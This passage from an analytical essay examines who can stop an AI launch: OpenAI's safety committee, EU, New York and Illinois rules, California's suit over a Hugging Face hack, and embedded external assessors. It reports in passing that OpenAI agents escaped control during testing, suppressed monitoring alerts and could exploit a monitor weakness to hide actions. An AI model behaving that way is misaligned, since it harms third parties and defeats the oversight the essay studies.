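OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware go further than SB 53. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Because a charity controlled the business, both officials could have challenged the change, but they allowed it in return for commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes California's agreement as binding and mentions an internal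 committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

Under the agreements, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the launch. When directors deal with safety and security questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

This is the clearest case of an outside party taking the final decision away from a chief executive. Because the committee can require a particular safeguard, it also decides when its concerns are resolved. Suppose Heron's developer had signed the same terms. If its chief executive launched Heron against the committee's order, she would be breaking an agreement with two states, and either state could take the company to court. If the committee had given no order, launching would not break the agreement.

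How often OpenAI's safety committee orders a delay depends partly on its independence. Altman left the committee in 2024. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, so he doesn't have to rely on managers to brief him. When OpenAI made the agreements, the other three members sat on both boards, where directors hear about the company's revenue as well as its models. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so a costly delay leaves it with less money for charity.

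Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until particular measures were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has halted any launches.

Some critics think the states settled for too little. In May 2026, while *Musk v. Altman* was being heard, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that evidence from the trial pointed to governance failures. Six months later Bonta sued OpenAI over its testing, not the restructuring.

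### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it as a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is more specific than SB 53 about who does what. A developer must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done properly. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and access to information. This resembles how the Navy divides work on submarines, except that all these people still work for the developer. The developer also judges for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable, and promises to go ahead only if it is.

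New York's RAISE Act came close to removing that discretion. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided that Heron was too dangerous, even if its release complied with the developer's framework. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Companies had a fair objection to the prohibition, since nobody has an agreed way to measure such a risk before release. But their internal reviewers already have to make release decisions despite the same difficulty.

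| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
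| Can officials keep a model off the market? | No such power in the law | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | No such power in the final law |

The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is the strongest in the table, but it covers only the European market, and models don't need approval before launch. Heron could be on sale for weeks before officials finished evaluating it. They could do even less about a model that employees were using in California but the company had never offered in Europe.

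Europe's fines are also much harder to dismiss as a business expense. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million there, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. The audits should make it harder to hide a skipped review, but an auditor who checked only the paperwork would not notice if a review's conclusions had been softened.

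### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, begins with the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls entirely foreseeable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

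The state also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the state's description of this admission is public so far. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a file it shouldn't have.

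California brought its two claims under laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of such testing outweighs its social value.

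One advantage of these laws here is that they do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. They can also make a safety promise binding on a company that never expected anyone to enforce it. If OpenAI told customers that it monitored its experiments constantly but did not, the statement could be unlawful even if no AI law required the monitoring.

The state objects in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during experiments. OpenAI has a reasonable answer to this part, since a developer cannot find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI removed the protections in an environment it had reason to think was insecure.

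OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed break-ins by their own models, but that does not show whether OpenAI followed its own policies. Pusateri's quoted statement did not address the claim that OpenAI broke them.

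The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. California's courts counted violations in a similar way in a case about pelvic mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, though profits from careless testing may be difficult to calculate.

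Of the remedies the state wants, an injunction would matter most to OpenAI's leaders, because only an injunction would take a choice away from them. The suit could force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In the spring, executives could answer a warning about monitoring by saying that the tests had to go ahead. If a judge had ordered the monitoring, the same answer could have put them in contempt of court.

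The suit might also bring out documents. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, possibly including whatever executives wrote before the tests resumed on 7 July.

But the case could make companies less open. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyer might conclude that publishing nothing is safer. This is an argument for making incident reports compulsory, so that companies cannot protect themselves by keeping quiet.

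Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. No court appears to have ruled on any of them by early December.

### What Altman promised and what the assessors got

In a lawsuit, a court examines leaders' decisions long after they made them. Embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months, can see a model while it is in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to start outside testing during training.

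OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose anything it removed.

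The exercise probably made OpenAI's models safer. It did not bind anyone, because OpenAI wanted its monitors to work and had no reason to resist the findings.

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms vary:

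| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
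| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and approved researchers, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | General lessons, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi, that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest to doing so, because it and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

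The assessors' access also differs from an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

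Suppose Heron's developer has 1,000 employees, and 12 of them know that a test was skipped. If the company picked 40 employees at random for assessors to interview, the chance of including at least one of the 12 would be about 39%, but the company could reduce that to zero by choosing only people who don't know. One of the 12 could approach the assessors herself, but her employer would hear about it, and she may remember the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn.

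Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, staff should by default share anything outside certain restricted categories, so all 12 employees could talk about the skipped test. This puts Anthropic at greater risk of losing secrets, and METR cannot stop a release under this agreement either.

### Publishing what OpenAI would rather keep quiet

Apollo negotiated some protection for its findings. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

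Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an assessor's right to describe its own limits essential. That right mattered within three weeks, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the complaint a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during discussions.

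Chen's reply doesn't rule out Meinke's account of the access so far, since OpenAI could have meant to start narrowly and widen it later. The talks were still going on in early December. Nightingale wrote that the access on offer was not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it is supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Transluce has also said its own pilot gives it less access than an employee has.

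OpenAI has legitimate reasons for caution, since assessors who learn how it trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, even without meaning to. But Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases the company can also approve the individual members of the assessment teams. A company that chooses its assessors, their subject and their interviews can learn a lot from them with little risk of an unwelcome surprise.

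The arrangement also matters to the debate about regulation. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and that companies can host specialists instead. The specialists know more than most officials, but they need the company's permission to enter the building, while an official with a court order does not.

### The White House Accord

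Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

OpenAI wrote that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. The company may well be right, because the accord requires less than Altman had promised 17 days earlier. A vague public commitment can make a more demanding one easier to forget. The accord could still discourage inaction, because a company that signed it and then refused all outside assessment would have to explain itself to the White House, and perhaps to customers.

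It also covers an auditor and a board committee in the same document, and each could supply what the other lacks. OpenAI's assessors cannot stop a launch, and the SSC, which can, may not have their evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A company could increase that influence by sending each assessor's findings to the committee before a release, unedited by managers. OpenAI has not announced such a rule. Under the present terms, if Heron's assessors finished their report on Friday, the committee could have allowed the launch on Tuesday without knowing what they had found.
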